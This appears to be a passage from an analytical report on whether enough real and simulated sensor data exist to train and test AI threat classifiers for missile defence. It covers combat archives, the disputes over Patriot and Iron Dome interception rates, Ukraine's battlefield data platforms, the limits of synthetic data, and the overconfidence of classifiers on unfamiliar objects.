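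| Red Sea, from late 2023 to January 2025 | Nearly 400 missiles and shells fired by US warships | Ships' radar and combat-system logs | US Navy | Mixed, since most wreckage sank |
| Iran's attacks on Israel, 2024 and 2025 | About 500 missiles and drones in 2024, about 1,550 in June 2025 | Radar and satellite tracks | Israel, the United States and partners | Good for missiles, less certain for drones |
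| Iran war of 2026 | More than 7,500 interceptions | Radar and satellite tracks from many networks | Each country separately | Mixed |
| Ordinary air traffic | About 45,000 US flights a day | Transponder messages and radar echoes | Civil authorities; armed forces for military radar | Very good for airliners, poor for small objects |

Flight tests produce the best-labelled data, because engineers build the target, choose its path and equip it to report its own position. But tests are expensive, and there are far too few of them to measure a small error rate. Range officers also clear aircraft out of the area beforehand, so the sensors record hardly anything else that resembles a target.

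The satellite record is larger. US satellites have watched for the heat of missile engines since 1970, and in the 2026 war they detected launches within seconds, according to Particle.news' *Epic Fury Deploys Lasers, Cyber Ops and Space Sensors*. Peacetime launches add to the record. The Pentagon counted about 135 Chinese test and training launches of ballistic missiles in 2021 alone. These recordings are directly relevant to recognising a launch from infrared data, which Carchidi and Palmer consider the minimum task for a model. There are probably enough recordings for common missile types, but the accuracy of their labels is harder to judge. Analysts often identify a foreign missile partly from its heat signature, so a model trained on their labels may repeat their guesses.

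Air traffic is the only source with millions of examples of harmless aircraft. Airliners broadcast their identity and position by transponder, and flight plans confirm both. But to train a classifier, a developer also needs the echoes that air-defence radars received from the same aircraft, and the armed forces hold those.

Small, slow objects have the least reliable labels. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, NORAD adjusted its radar filters to detect such objects, and US fighters shot down three of them in three days. Officials later said all three were probably harmless but have not identified them with certainty. Before that change, NORAD's software discarded many echoes from such objects, so an archive of its tracks would have contained few of them.

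### What makes data sufficient

A model trained on ten thousand recordings of one type of drone learns little about cruise missiles. A collection has to cover each kind of threat, at different heights and in different weather, as the sensors used in service would record it. Recordings from a single raid also resemble one another because the same radar tracked the same model of drone on the same night. Statisticians estimate the independent information in such a collection by dividing the number of recordings by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of recordings per raid and r is the correlation between results within a raid. If 1,000 drone recordings come from 20 raids of 50 and r is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 170 independent recordings.

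Wrong labels limit what a test can establish. Suppose a tester runs a perfect classifier on a million tracks labelled "harmless", but one in 1,000 was really hostile. The classifier will correctly raise 1,000 alarms, and the tester will count them all as false. The measured false-alarm rate will be one in 1,000, although the true rate is zero. Tests on such an archive could not establish whether software meets a requirement of one false alarm per million tracks, which is roughly the rate needed when threats are rare.

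Examples of harmless aircraft matter just as much, because the false-alarm rate depends on them alone. The war in Ukraine is the largest source of recorded air attacks, but Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights on the first day of the Russian invasion, so its recordings since then contain almost no airliners. Developers could add airliners from peacetime archives, but different radars recorded those under different conditions. A model might learn to distinguish the archives rather than the aircraft and still score well in tests on the combined data.

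The most dangerous situations may not appear in any archive. An airliner's transponder might fail and the aircraft leave its route during a drone raid, or somebody might load test data into a live warning system, as happened in 1979. Recording more ordinary air traffic adds such cases very slowly. Developers can stage some of them with real aircraft or generate artificial data, but the evidence then depends on how well they imagined the event.

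Data also go out of date as tactics change. After the poor results of its first attack in 2024, Iran left drones and cruise missiles out of the second and fired more ballistic missiles, according to FPRI. By July 2026 it was again combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles, according to Turse's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). New tactics can also spread from one war to another. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), from JINSA, a Washington institute that works on US–Israeli security ties, traces some of Iran's drone tactics to Russian innovations in Ukraine. This makes Ukrainian recordings more useful elsewhere, but only if they reach other developers before the tactics change again.

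Finally, developers and testers need permission to use the data. Rafferty said commanders need a way to move information from top secret to lower classifications so they can make engagement decisions faster. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, describes the Space Force's command systems as "siloed" and wants software to connect them. Both statements support Dan Knight's view that much of the data is in the wrong places, at least for live operations.

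### How combat records mislead

A combat archive contains only the attacks that an enemy chose to make. Iran could see what happened to its first large salvo against Israel before it planned the next. A defender with records of only the first attack would have had reason to prepare mainly for slow drones arriving alongside missiles. An adversary planning to attack a new network would also be able to study how earlier attacks fared, and would benefit more if it knew which of them the developers had studied.

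Defenders' choices also shape the record. Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile-defence programme, studied the 2014 Gaza war using open sources. According to Aviation Week's *A Matter Of Perspective*, he found that Palestinian groups fired almost 2,200 rockets at areas Iron Dome protected, and that the system classified about half as threats and engaged them. Analysts can check whether it classified the rest correctly by looking at where they landed. This works because Iron Dome was predicting where each rocket would land, and nobody doubted that the rockets were hostile.

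Identification is harder to check afterwards. Suppose software mistakes a drone for a bird, nobody fires and the drone crashes in an empty field. The archive may still contain the label "bird". A model trained on the archive would learn the error, and a tester using the same archive would count the same mistake as correct. Labels can also be wrong after a shot. If an interceptor destroys an object and nobody recovers the pieces, the label may record only what the crew believed when it fired.

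The sensors changed during the 2026 war. US General Stephen Whiting confirmed that Iran had hit key radars (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'*). JINSA found that strikes on radars and their communications links had eroded the warning network. Recordings from the first day and the fifth week may therefore come from very different sets of sensors. A developer who wants a model to work in a damaged network needs the later recordings, but these are likely to have more gaps and less certain labels.

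### What an interception rate measures

On 3 March 2026, the United Arab Emirates reported that it had detected 186 Iranian ballistic missiles since the war began. According to Reuters' *Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (2026), defenders intercepted 172, 13 fell into the sea and one landed in the country. The interception rate is 92% counting all 186 missiles, but more than 99% if the 13 that fell into the sea were never a threat and crews rightly left them alone. The published figures do not show which calculation is fairer.

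The Emirati count of detected drones may also include some that the network missed. Defenders intercepted 755 of the 812 drones that the ministry counted as detected, and the other 57 fell inside the country. Either the sensors detected every drone that arrived, or the ministry added some after finding where they hit.

Comparisons between countries are even weaker. CSIS found that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only interceptions, while Kuwait and, for a time, the Emirates also reported detections. It was unclear whether the figures included missiles that US forces shot down. CSIS considered interception rates of 80 to 90% plausible because they matched Ukraine's best results, but the United States had not independently verified them.

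Around 9 March the Emirates stopped giving separate figures for detections and interceptions. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) that this was for a military reason, since Iran could infer from each published interception that its opponent had at least one interceptor fewer. Such secrecy is reasonable in a war, but it leaves outsiders with a broken series of figures just as the defences come under more strain.

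Even the totals for the whole war differ between sources. Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* gives more than 1,000 drones and over 700 ballistic missiles, far below Cooper's totals. The lower figures probably cover US forces alone, while Cooper included Israel and the Arab partners. US Central Command did not give TWZ separate numbers for the Navy and Air Force.

An average interception rate can also hide sharp changes from one day to the next. In June 2025 a senior Israeli intelligence official told NBC News that defenders had intercepted about 65% of Iranian missiles in the past 24 hours, down from nearly 90% the day before, according to EurAsian Times' *From 90% To 65%*. A tester would want to know whether the missiles, the tactics or the supply of interceptors had changed, but couldn't tell from the percentages alone.

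None of these rates measures how often a network wrongly decides to fire. To measure that, testers also need to know how many harmless tracks the network evaluated and what it did about each one.

### The arguments over Patriot and Iron Dome

The best-known dispute about missile-defence data began after the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Army's project manager for Patriot said that the system had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a disabled Scud, that the target was destroyed in only about 9% of cases. Another 16% had weaker evidence, including radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The 9% is not an estimate of Patriot's success rate, because many successes could have left no proof.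 The Army had not collected the performance data needed to settle the dispute.

GAO had testified earlier that two principal documents did not support the 70% figure. Hildreth (1992), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, questioned whether the Army's data were complete and consistent.

The most prominent critic was Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, who argued that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads. He relied heavily on 140 videos from television crews. Experts whom GAO consulted said the footage was not a reliable record of hits and misses, because it lacked depth and the picture quality was poor. Postol did not have adequate evidence for his claim, and neither did those who defended Patriot's record.

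Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode. The Army's evaluators could take the same signs as evidence of a successful interception. Without comparing engaged and unengaged missiles, they could not tell how much of the damage the interceptors had caused. Evaluators of any automated network face the same problem, since a target may fall short or fail for reasons unrelated to the shot.

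There was a similar argument over Iron Dome after Israel's Gaza campaign of November 2012. According to The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*, Israel claimed 421 interceptions, or 85% of the rockets it engaged. For the 2014 war it claimed 735 interceptions, or 92%, which implies about 800 engagements. Rubin's open-source estimate was closer to 1,100 engagements.

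*How Many Rockets Did Iron Dome Shoot Down?* (Shapir, 2013) reports that Postol and two colleagues put Iron Dome's 2012 interception rate at 5%, when Israel was claiming 87%. Richard Lloyd, another American critic, estimated 30 to 40% after viewing the same footage, according to the Jewish Journal. The two critical estimates differ by a factor of at least six, which is good evidence that the footage could not settle the matter.

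Rubin replied that analysts had reconstructed every engagement and that the results matched the official figures, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Dominant Dome*. A reply in The Jerusalem Post's *Is the Iron Dome effective?* explained that the videos were inadequate because a viewer has to see the paths of the rocket and the interceptor together, and only Israel's military sensors recorded both. Israel keeps that data secret because it would reveal how well the sensors can detect and track objects.

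In 2014, Postol again put the rate below 5%. The Forward's *MIT Expert Says Israel's Much-Vaunted Iron Dome Only 5% Effective* reported that he used photographs, videos and insurance claims, and attributed the low casualties to shelters, warnings and the rockets' small size. Rubin answered that the critics had relied on a few images and ignored the statistics on attacks, interceptions and damage.

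Israel's account is stronger because its analysts had the relevant sensor data. But The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* points out that outsiders cannot verify this account and Israel has a reason to make its interceptors look excellent to the people firing rockets. The article describes the 2012 rate as probably overstated but still respectable, which seems a fair reading of incomplete evidence.

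The Army never collected the data needed to settle the Patriot dispute, while Israel appears to have collected the data relevant to its own dispute and kept them secret. Israel can still use secret recordings to improve its software, but other governments and the public have little basis for trusting that software. Americans could likewise have little basis for trusting Golden Dome if the programme holds good data but keeps them secret.

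### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has gone further than any other country in sharing wartime recordings with developers. In January 2026 its defence-technology agency, Brave1, opened the Dataroom, a secure platform built with the US software company Palantir. The first aim was to help interceptor drones find Shahed-type attack drones (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). At first only Ukrainian companies could use the platform. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes the contents as ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets.

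A second platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million images in which people or software have marked the objects. Most of the images come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, according to the Ministry of Defence (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The marked objects include tanks, artillery, infantry and air-defence systems, as well as Shahed and reconnaissance drones. Ukraine decided in March to give allies access (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026).

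Britain was the first foreign government to join. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that the British prime minister signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose ways of using the platform. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect its soldiers. British companies work inside a secure environment and cannot download the underlying data.

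Ukraine now plans to merge the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs. By late November 2026, more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. Denmark had also joined Britain as a partner in Avengers Labs. These figures come from a Ukrainian-language report, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*.

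The platforms have features that a larger air-defence network would need. They use real combat data, the ministry keeps adding to them, and many developers can work on the same material without removing it from the platforms. Because the ministry keeps the recordings, it could also withhold some from developers and use them for testing.

The data suit a narrower task than Golden Dome's. The images are mostly useful for a drone that has to recognise something on camera, often after a person or another sensor has sent it toward the target, whereas a national network has to classify radar and infrared tracks at long range. The ministry does not say what share of the 5 million images shows objects in the air, and its list of targets contains no airliners, private aeroplanes or birds. The data are also less current because of the delay that protects soldiers.

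The ministry reports that a system trained on the Avengers images finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, while processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It does not give a false-alarm rate. A 70% detection rate could be very useful to an analyst who looks at each marked object, but it would be weak evidence for letting software fire.

*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that new interceptor drones already destroy Shaheds autonomously and that one developer can automate 95% of the interception process. The 95% measures how much of the process is automated, not how often interceptions succeed. A high degree of automation is easier to justify in Ukraine, where the airspace is closed to airliners, than around London or New York.

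### The Pentagon's call for better threat models

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a tool called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. It would combine video, satellite images, radar readings and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. According to the call, described in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), today's tools have trouble telling apart objects that are close together, following new threats and keeping "threat models current".

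Officials rarely acknowledge so directly that the tools struggle to stay current, but this acknowledgement does not establish why. Analysts may lack new examples, in which case new observations are needed. Or they may have the examples but take too long to update the models, a problem that better software could largely solve.

The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The tool should give each alert a confidence score and be able to work with an analyst taking part, under a person's supervision, or automatically. These uses need very different evidence, because an analyst can discard a doubtful alert but an automated system might pass it straight to the next stage.

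Contractors also have to show that their systems are significantly faster and more accurate than existing ones. This comparison can help the Pentagon choose a product, but it cannot establish that the product is reliable enough to inform an automatic shot. If a new system cuts false alarms from 100 a month to 20, that is a large improvement, but 20 may still be far too many.

Other Pentagon projects have similar aims. The Missile Defense Agency has sought better software to classify the objects its early-warning radars detect, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025). These projects suggest that officials consider classification unfinished, but they do not show how much data the agencies already hold.

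### Which threats have enough data

The data are strongest for short-range rockets. Israel has records of thousands of engagements involving a few familiar types of rocket, and analysts can check where the rockets landed. Rockets follow fairly predictable paths, and few civilian objects fly like them. These data should be enough to test software that chooses which rockets to engage around Israeli cities. Another country would need both access to these data and recordings from its own sensors.

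Drones have the most examples, but their labels are perhaps the least settled. Jean Loup Samaan of the National University of Singapore told Breaking Defense that drones are hard for radar to follow because they fly low and change course. JINSA found that drones scored more than twice as many hits as missiles in the 2026 war. Developers probably have enough images to train software that recognises a Shahed at close range in daylight. They have much less data for telling an attack drone from a friendly drone, a hobby drone or a large bird on radar at long range. Designs also change quickly. Ukraine's top commander said in January that Russia could make more than 400 Shahed-type drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, so a new version could soon outnumber the older ones in the archives.

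Russia has fired thousands of cruise missiles at Ukraine, but other recent wars have added few. The United Arab Emirates had reported only eight by 8 March 2026, compared with 1,422 drones. Ukraine's recordings should help a model learn how a cruise missile flies, but they can't establish how often the model would mistake an airliner or business jet for a missile, because they include no such aircraft. This is probably the most serious gap in data from the lower atmosphere for a network defending a country whose airspace is open to civilian flights.

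There are good combat data on intercepting short- and medium-range ballistic missiles, with more than 1,500 interceptions in the 2026 war alone. These missiles fly high and fast, which makes them easier to distinguish from civilian air traffic. The damage after an interception can be less clear. More than half of the missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2026 carried cluster warheads, according to JINSA, and these could still cause scattered damage after an interceptor hit the missile. No country has fired an intercontinental missile in war, and the roughly 20 US intercept tests against long-range targets cover a small part of what an adversary might send.

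The amount of data on hypersonic weapons depends on the type. Russia has used very fast missiles against Ukraine, but some follow paths much like those of ordinary ballistic missiles. Public combat records contain little or nothing on gliders that manoeuvre for most of their flight, so test launches are the main source, and foreign governments rarely share the details. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was still looking for low-cost sensors that could track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and pick out decoys. It planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. Recordings from older sensors may not match what the new ones detect.

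Interception from space during a missile's powered ascent has no combat record. A Space Force notice in HigherGov's *Space-Based Interceptors* describes the weapons as technology the service still has to develop and demonstrate. Satellites have recorded many launches, which can help software detect a rocket and estimate its type. But every intercontinental missile recorded was launched in a test or exercise, and none of the space rockets needed to be intercepted. A missile produces much the same heat in a test as in an attack. Its direction and the political situation may help distinguish the two, but these recordings include no real attack that could be used to check the software's classifications.

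## Simulated and synthetic data

No sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, but engineers can calculate roughly what a sensor would detect during one. Artificial sensor data produced by a simulation or a generative model are called synthetic data. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which develops most of the US missile-defence system, relies on simulations because it cannot stage enough flight tests to cover every kind of attack. Developers can produce almost any quantity of synthetic data, but it is much harder to show that the data resemble what real sensors would record, especially for a new threat.

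### Three ways to fill the gaps

Physics-based simulation starts from a description of an object's shape, materials and flight path. For radar, the program calculates how waves would bounce off each surface and return to the antenna, then adds the blur and noise of the radar being modelled. The labels are always right because an engineer chose the object. The engineer can also repeat a raid in different weather or add an airliner with a broken transponder, which would be too dangerous to stage with live weapons. Simulation could therefore supply scenes missing from the Ukrainian archives, in which cruise missiles and airliners are in the same sky.

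Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment, such as a radar's signal processor, to a simulation that feeds it artificial signals. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and a related one, software-in-the-loop, which runs a weapon's actual code on simulated equipment. Both can expose faults that a simpler simulation would miss, such as a processor that falls behind when 200 tracks arrive at once. But the signals still come from a simulation, so if it models a missile inaccurately, the real hardware will be tested on inaccurate signals.

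Generative models learn patterns from measurements or the output of slower simulations, then produce similar data or fill in missing data. Grimes and colleagues, of the defence contractor Intuitive, propose hiding parts of a drone's radar signature and training a model to restore them, so that it could later complete a partial signature from an unfamiliar drone. They also trained a model to find the simulation settings that would reproduce a real test flight, which gave them more confidence in simulating similar flights. They do not give error rates for either method.

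### What the makers know and what they assume

A simulation can produce results its makers did not expect. If they know a missile's shape, they can calculate its radar echo from an angle no one has measured, but not the effect of something they don't know about, such as a new coating or a decoy that gives off the same heat as a warhead.

Information theory has a formal version of this point. Let θ be an unknown property of a threat, D everything the makers know that bears on it, and G the synthetic data they generate from D. Then

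I(θ; G) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This result, called the data-processing inequality, holds for any generative model and any amount of output. Synthetic data can make existing knowledge easier for a training procedure to use, which is often valuable, but they cannot add to it.

Developers can partly compensate for uncertainty about a weapon by varying its properties in simulation. If a missile's top speed might be anywhere from five to eight times the speed of sound, they can simulate the whole range, and the real missile's speed will probably fall within it. They still have to think of the right property to vary and choose a wide enough range.

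Runs of one simulator share its assumptions, so their errors are correlated, and the formula for related recordings from the discussion of combat data applies to them too. If the correlation is 0.1, then 10,000 runs provide about as much information about the real world as ten independent observations, and so do a million runs.

### A limit on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when conditions change. Let S stand for the training conditions and T for the conditions of use. For any model h in a given family of models,

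ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) is the model's error rate in training conditions (S), and ε_T(h) is its error rate in use (T). The term d(S, T) measures the difference between the two sets of conditions. Half of it, ½ d(S, T), is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The term λ is the lowest combined error, in S plus T, that any one model in the family achieves, so it is large when no single model can fit both.

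To prove this, let h* be that best single model. In use, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree in use at most ½ d(S, T) more often than in training conditions, where their disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' error rates there. Combining these bounds gives the formula, where λ is the sum of h*'s error rates in training conditions and in use.

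Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of simulated tracks, ½ d is 8% and λ is 2%. Its error rate in use could be as high as 11%. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual rate might be much lower, but the simulation result would not guarantee a rate of 1%.

Developers can estimate d without labels by mixing observations from S and T and training another model to tell which set each one came from. If the best model in the family can only guess, the two sets are similar in the ways that affect such models. This method needs observations from both sets. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter moving to a new user, whose inbox already contains messages for comparison. No such observations exist for a missile that has never flown. If developers simulated the missile, they would be measuring the difference between two simulations.

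λ is harder still to estimate, because it depends on correct labels from T. Suppose every drone of a certain model is hostile in the training data, but a friendly army later buys the same drone. If the sensors record nothing that separates the two groups, no classifier can be right about both, and more simulated flights will not help.

The formula also concerns average error, which could be low even if the classifier misses every missile of a new type. If that missile accounts for one in 100,000 tracks, missing it every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to the overall error rate. An adversary can make this problem worse by choosing weapons that the defender has not simulated.

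Real examples help even when there are few of them. Ben-David and colleagues show that developers can give a handful of labelled examples from T extra weight in training, and that the difference between S and T matters less as that weight rises. This is one reason a single well-recorded flight test can be more useful than thousands of additional simulated ones. But a model that relies on very few examples may learn details peculiar to them.

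### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, he said that an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, and the program was right about 25% of the time.

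The well-known 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy. Simpson found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. He did not say that the data were synthetic, so the experiment is evidence about distribution shift in general.

The evidence is also rather thin, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson did not say how many images the test included. The program is at least five years old, and newer models may cope much better with a change of angle. The experiment still illustrates how a program can fail on a familiar kind of object without reporting lower confidence.

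### Training on simulated images and testing on real ones

More recent experiments have directly measured the gap between simulated and real data. They use synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground. ("Synthetic" here describes the antenna, not the data.) In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers only on simulated images of ten vehicles, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, and tested the classifiers on real images from MSTAR, a public collection. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet without adjusting them to match the test vehicles.

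In a follow-up study, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues examined how the ground under a vehicle affects the result, since radar waves bounce between the two. The table gives the main scores from both studies. MOCEM and Salsa are the simulators.

| Year | Simulated training images | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
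| 2025 | MOCEM | Real | 80.6% |
| 2025 | Salsa | Real | 86.4% |
| 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa together | Real | 87.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, no reflections between vehicle and ground | Real | 77.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, flat ground | Real | 79.4% |
| 2026 | Salsa, nine kinds of rough ground | Real | 87% |
| 2026 | Salsa, nine kinds of rough ground | Simulated | 93.6% |

Scores of 87 or 88% without any real training images are impressive, and much better than some earlier attempts, but they depend on details that a developer might easily have left out. In 2025 the choice of simulator alone changed the score by almost six percentage points, with the same 3D models, materials and learning method. In 2026 the best single choice of rough ground raised the score by seven points over flat ground. The researchers could identify the better choices because they had real images to test against. For a threat that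 no sensor has recorded, they would have had no way to rank several plausible simulations.

The last two rows matter most for testing. The same kind of classifier had an error rate of 13% on real images and 6.4% on simulated ones, even though the team had made the simulated test images harder to try to imitate the gap between simulation and reality. Testing only on simulated images would have underestimated the error rate by about half.

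Other researchers had earlier reached an even higher accuracy, almost 95% on real images, after training on SAMPLE, a public set of matched real and simulated images. According to Camus and colleagues, the makers of SAMPLE had used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to make the simulated images match, and the images covered only a limited range of angles. Accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. A defender would rarely know an enemy's new missile in such detail.

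Generative models have been less helpful with new objects. Several teams have used them to make simulated radar images look more real, in one case with accuracy of almost 95%. But these models must be trained on real images, and in an earlier experiment, Camus and others found that the model could not improve images of vehicle types missing from its training data.

The two Camus studies warrant caution. Most of the researchers work for Scalian DS, the French company that develops both simulators, and the French defence ministry helped fund the work. For the 2026 study, the researchers also used the real test images to decide how finely to trace the radar waves, so the scores may be slightly high. However, the 2025 study reports similar results from a trial with different targets and a different radar, in which the team had never seen the test images.

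Parked vehicles are also very different from objects in flight. The test included only the ten known types, and the classifiers did not have to pick out a few threats among thousands of harmless objects. Even without those difficulties, their error rate of 12 or 13% was far from the one false alarm per million tracks that a network might need when threats are rare. Camus and colleagues concluded that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting simulations and checking the finished classifier than for training it. If that also holds for air defence, developers should reserve much of their scarce real data for testing.

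### C3 AI's thousandfold increase

MDA has worked with the software company C3 AI on a generative model of missile threats. In its brochure *Enterprise AI for Missile Defense Modeling and Simulation* (2025), C3 AI claims a thousandfold increase in the threat data available for a given scenario and a 99% cut in the time needed to generate them. The company says it trained the model on more than 250,000 missile trajectories, containing 26 billion data points, and a companion model on 390 million points of infrared data.

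The brochure lists high-fidelity simulation data among the inputs and does not mention recordings of real missiles, so the product seems to be mainly a fast imitation of slower simulations. According to C3 AI, MDA currently makes only enough threat data for minimum test coverage. A faster tool could be very useful because it would let engineers try many more variations of an attack, but a close imitation of a simulation would also reproduce the simulation's mistakes.

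C3 AI says MDA's experts validated the work but does not describe what they compared. They may have checked that the generated trajectories matched those from the original simulation. A stronger check would compare the generated trajectories with radar tracks of real missiles that were not used to train the model. For software that decides whether to fire, the most relevant check would be whether training on the generated data reduced errors on real tracks. The brochure gives no error figure for any of these checks.

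The company demonstrated its method on one "representative threat object" and expected to finish a full definition of a threat by the end of fiscal year 2025. The trajectories give the missile's position only once a second. That may be enough for deciding where to put radars, but a tracking program that takes several readings a second would need more frequent positions.

The brochure also describes the platform as "accredited", which could mislead a reader. The term refers to an Authority to Operate, a security approval for running software on a government network. That approval does not establish that the generated missiles behave like real ones.

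### What accreditation establishes

Accreditation is an official finding that a simulation is good enough for a stated use. Engineers first verify that the program does what its designers intended, then validate it by comparing its output with real measurements. An official then decides whether the match is close enough. A simulation may be good enough for training crews but too crude for estimating how often an interceptor will hit.

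Grimes and colleagues write that accrediting a threat model usually takes many rounds of work over several months, while an enemy can modify a drone within weeks. Some models are therefore out of date before anyone can use them. The contractor has an interest in selling a faster method, but the Pentagon's test office describes much the same problem.

*Missile Defense* (GAO, 2018) found that the US Missile Defense Agency had used many simulation models in operational ground tests between 2015 and 2017 without accrediting them for that purpose, and had not told some decision-makers about the models' limitations. In August 2023, accreditation officials told GAO that only a small number of models still lacked accreditation, but GAO has kept its recommendation open.

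The latest detailed public findings, from March 2026, are in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The chapter likewise reports that MDA is getting its models accredited faster, but finds that "significant gaps remain". There is still no accredited model of Patriot, and MDA has not validated its models of the debris left by an interception. This is compatible with what GAO heard in 2023, because a short list of unaccredited models can include very important ones.

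Debris matters for the decision to fire again. After a hit, the sensors may detect dozens of fragments, and the software has to work out whether a warhead is still among them. If the simulated fragments are unrealistic, so is any simulated test of that decision. DOT&E wants MDA to carry out intercept flights against realistic targets before its official simulation runs, so that engineers have real debris to compare with. Some expensive flight tests are therefore still needed to accredit a simulation.

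DOT&E has also warned since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than MDA develops targets and threat models. It recommends "parametric" threats, whose properties testers can vary across a range. C3 AI's tool is meant to provide something similar. The March report covers a period before MDA planned to start filling the tool's threat library, so it does not show whether the tool has helped.

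MDA ran five hardware-in-the-loop ground tests in fiscal year 2025. They are useful, since a rehearsal before the current series exposed many integration problems. But MDA has sometimes struggled to keep its test equipment running in real time as the simulated threats and weapons became more complex. It was also developing a separate digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system, but stopped funding it in fiscal year 2024 and did not resume the following year. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

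MDA may get more money for simulation. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) criticised the agency for planning major decisions about its next long-range interceptor using simulations that did not fully represent how crews would use it. The Pentagon rejected most of GAO's recommendations at first but later took steps that satisfied GAO. MDA's budget submission for fiscal year 2027, which is still only a request, would roughly triple the planned funding for modelling and simulation over five years, adding about $100 million a year.

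The public may find it hard to follow what happens next. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the test office, which has also lost staff, had removed all its public reports from its website by the end of August 2026.

The recommendations in the March report concern enemy missiles, jamming, countermeasures, debris, the size of raids and cyberattacks, but not better simulation of civilian aircraft. That omission is understandable for a system built mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but Golden Dome is also supposed to stop cruise missiles, which fly much lower. A simulation good enough to estimate how often interceptors hit may contain no airliners, so its accreditation would not be evidence that the software would hold fire when one appeared.

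## Unfamiliar objects, decoys and confidence scores

No archive or simulation covers everything a network will encounter in service. The software will eventually have to handle a new kind of drone, a rare aircraft or a decoy. Unlike a person, an ordinary classifier has no output for "I don't know what that is". Engineers can add one in several ways, but these methods work much better on some unfamiliar objects than on others.

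### How a classifier can be confident about something new

A typical classifier computes a score for each class in its training data, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

Suppose the classes are cruise missile, airliner and bird, and the radar picks up a jet-powered research drone. The drone might score 7 as a cruise missile, 2 as an airliner and 1 as a bird, which the formula converts to a 99.1% probability that it is a cruise missile. The drone does resemble a missile more than an airliner or a bird, and the formula turns that comparison into near certainty because it assigns no probability to "none of these".

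Traditional classifiers generally have to assign every object to one of the classes they were trained on, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) report in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* that this leads to overconfident mistakes when new drones appear. Adding an "other" class helps only partly, because developers have to fill it with examples and the next new object may resemble none of them.

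### Rain, a new drone and a decoy

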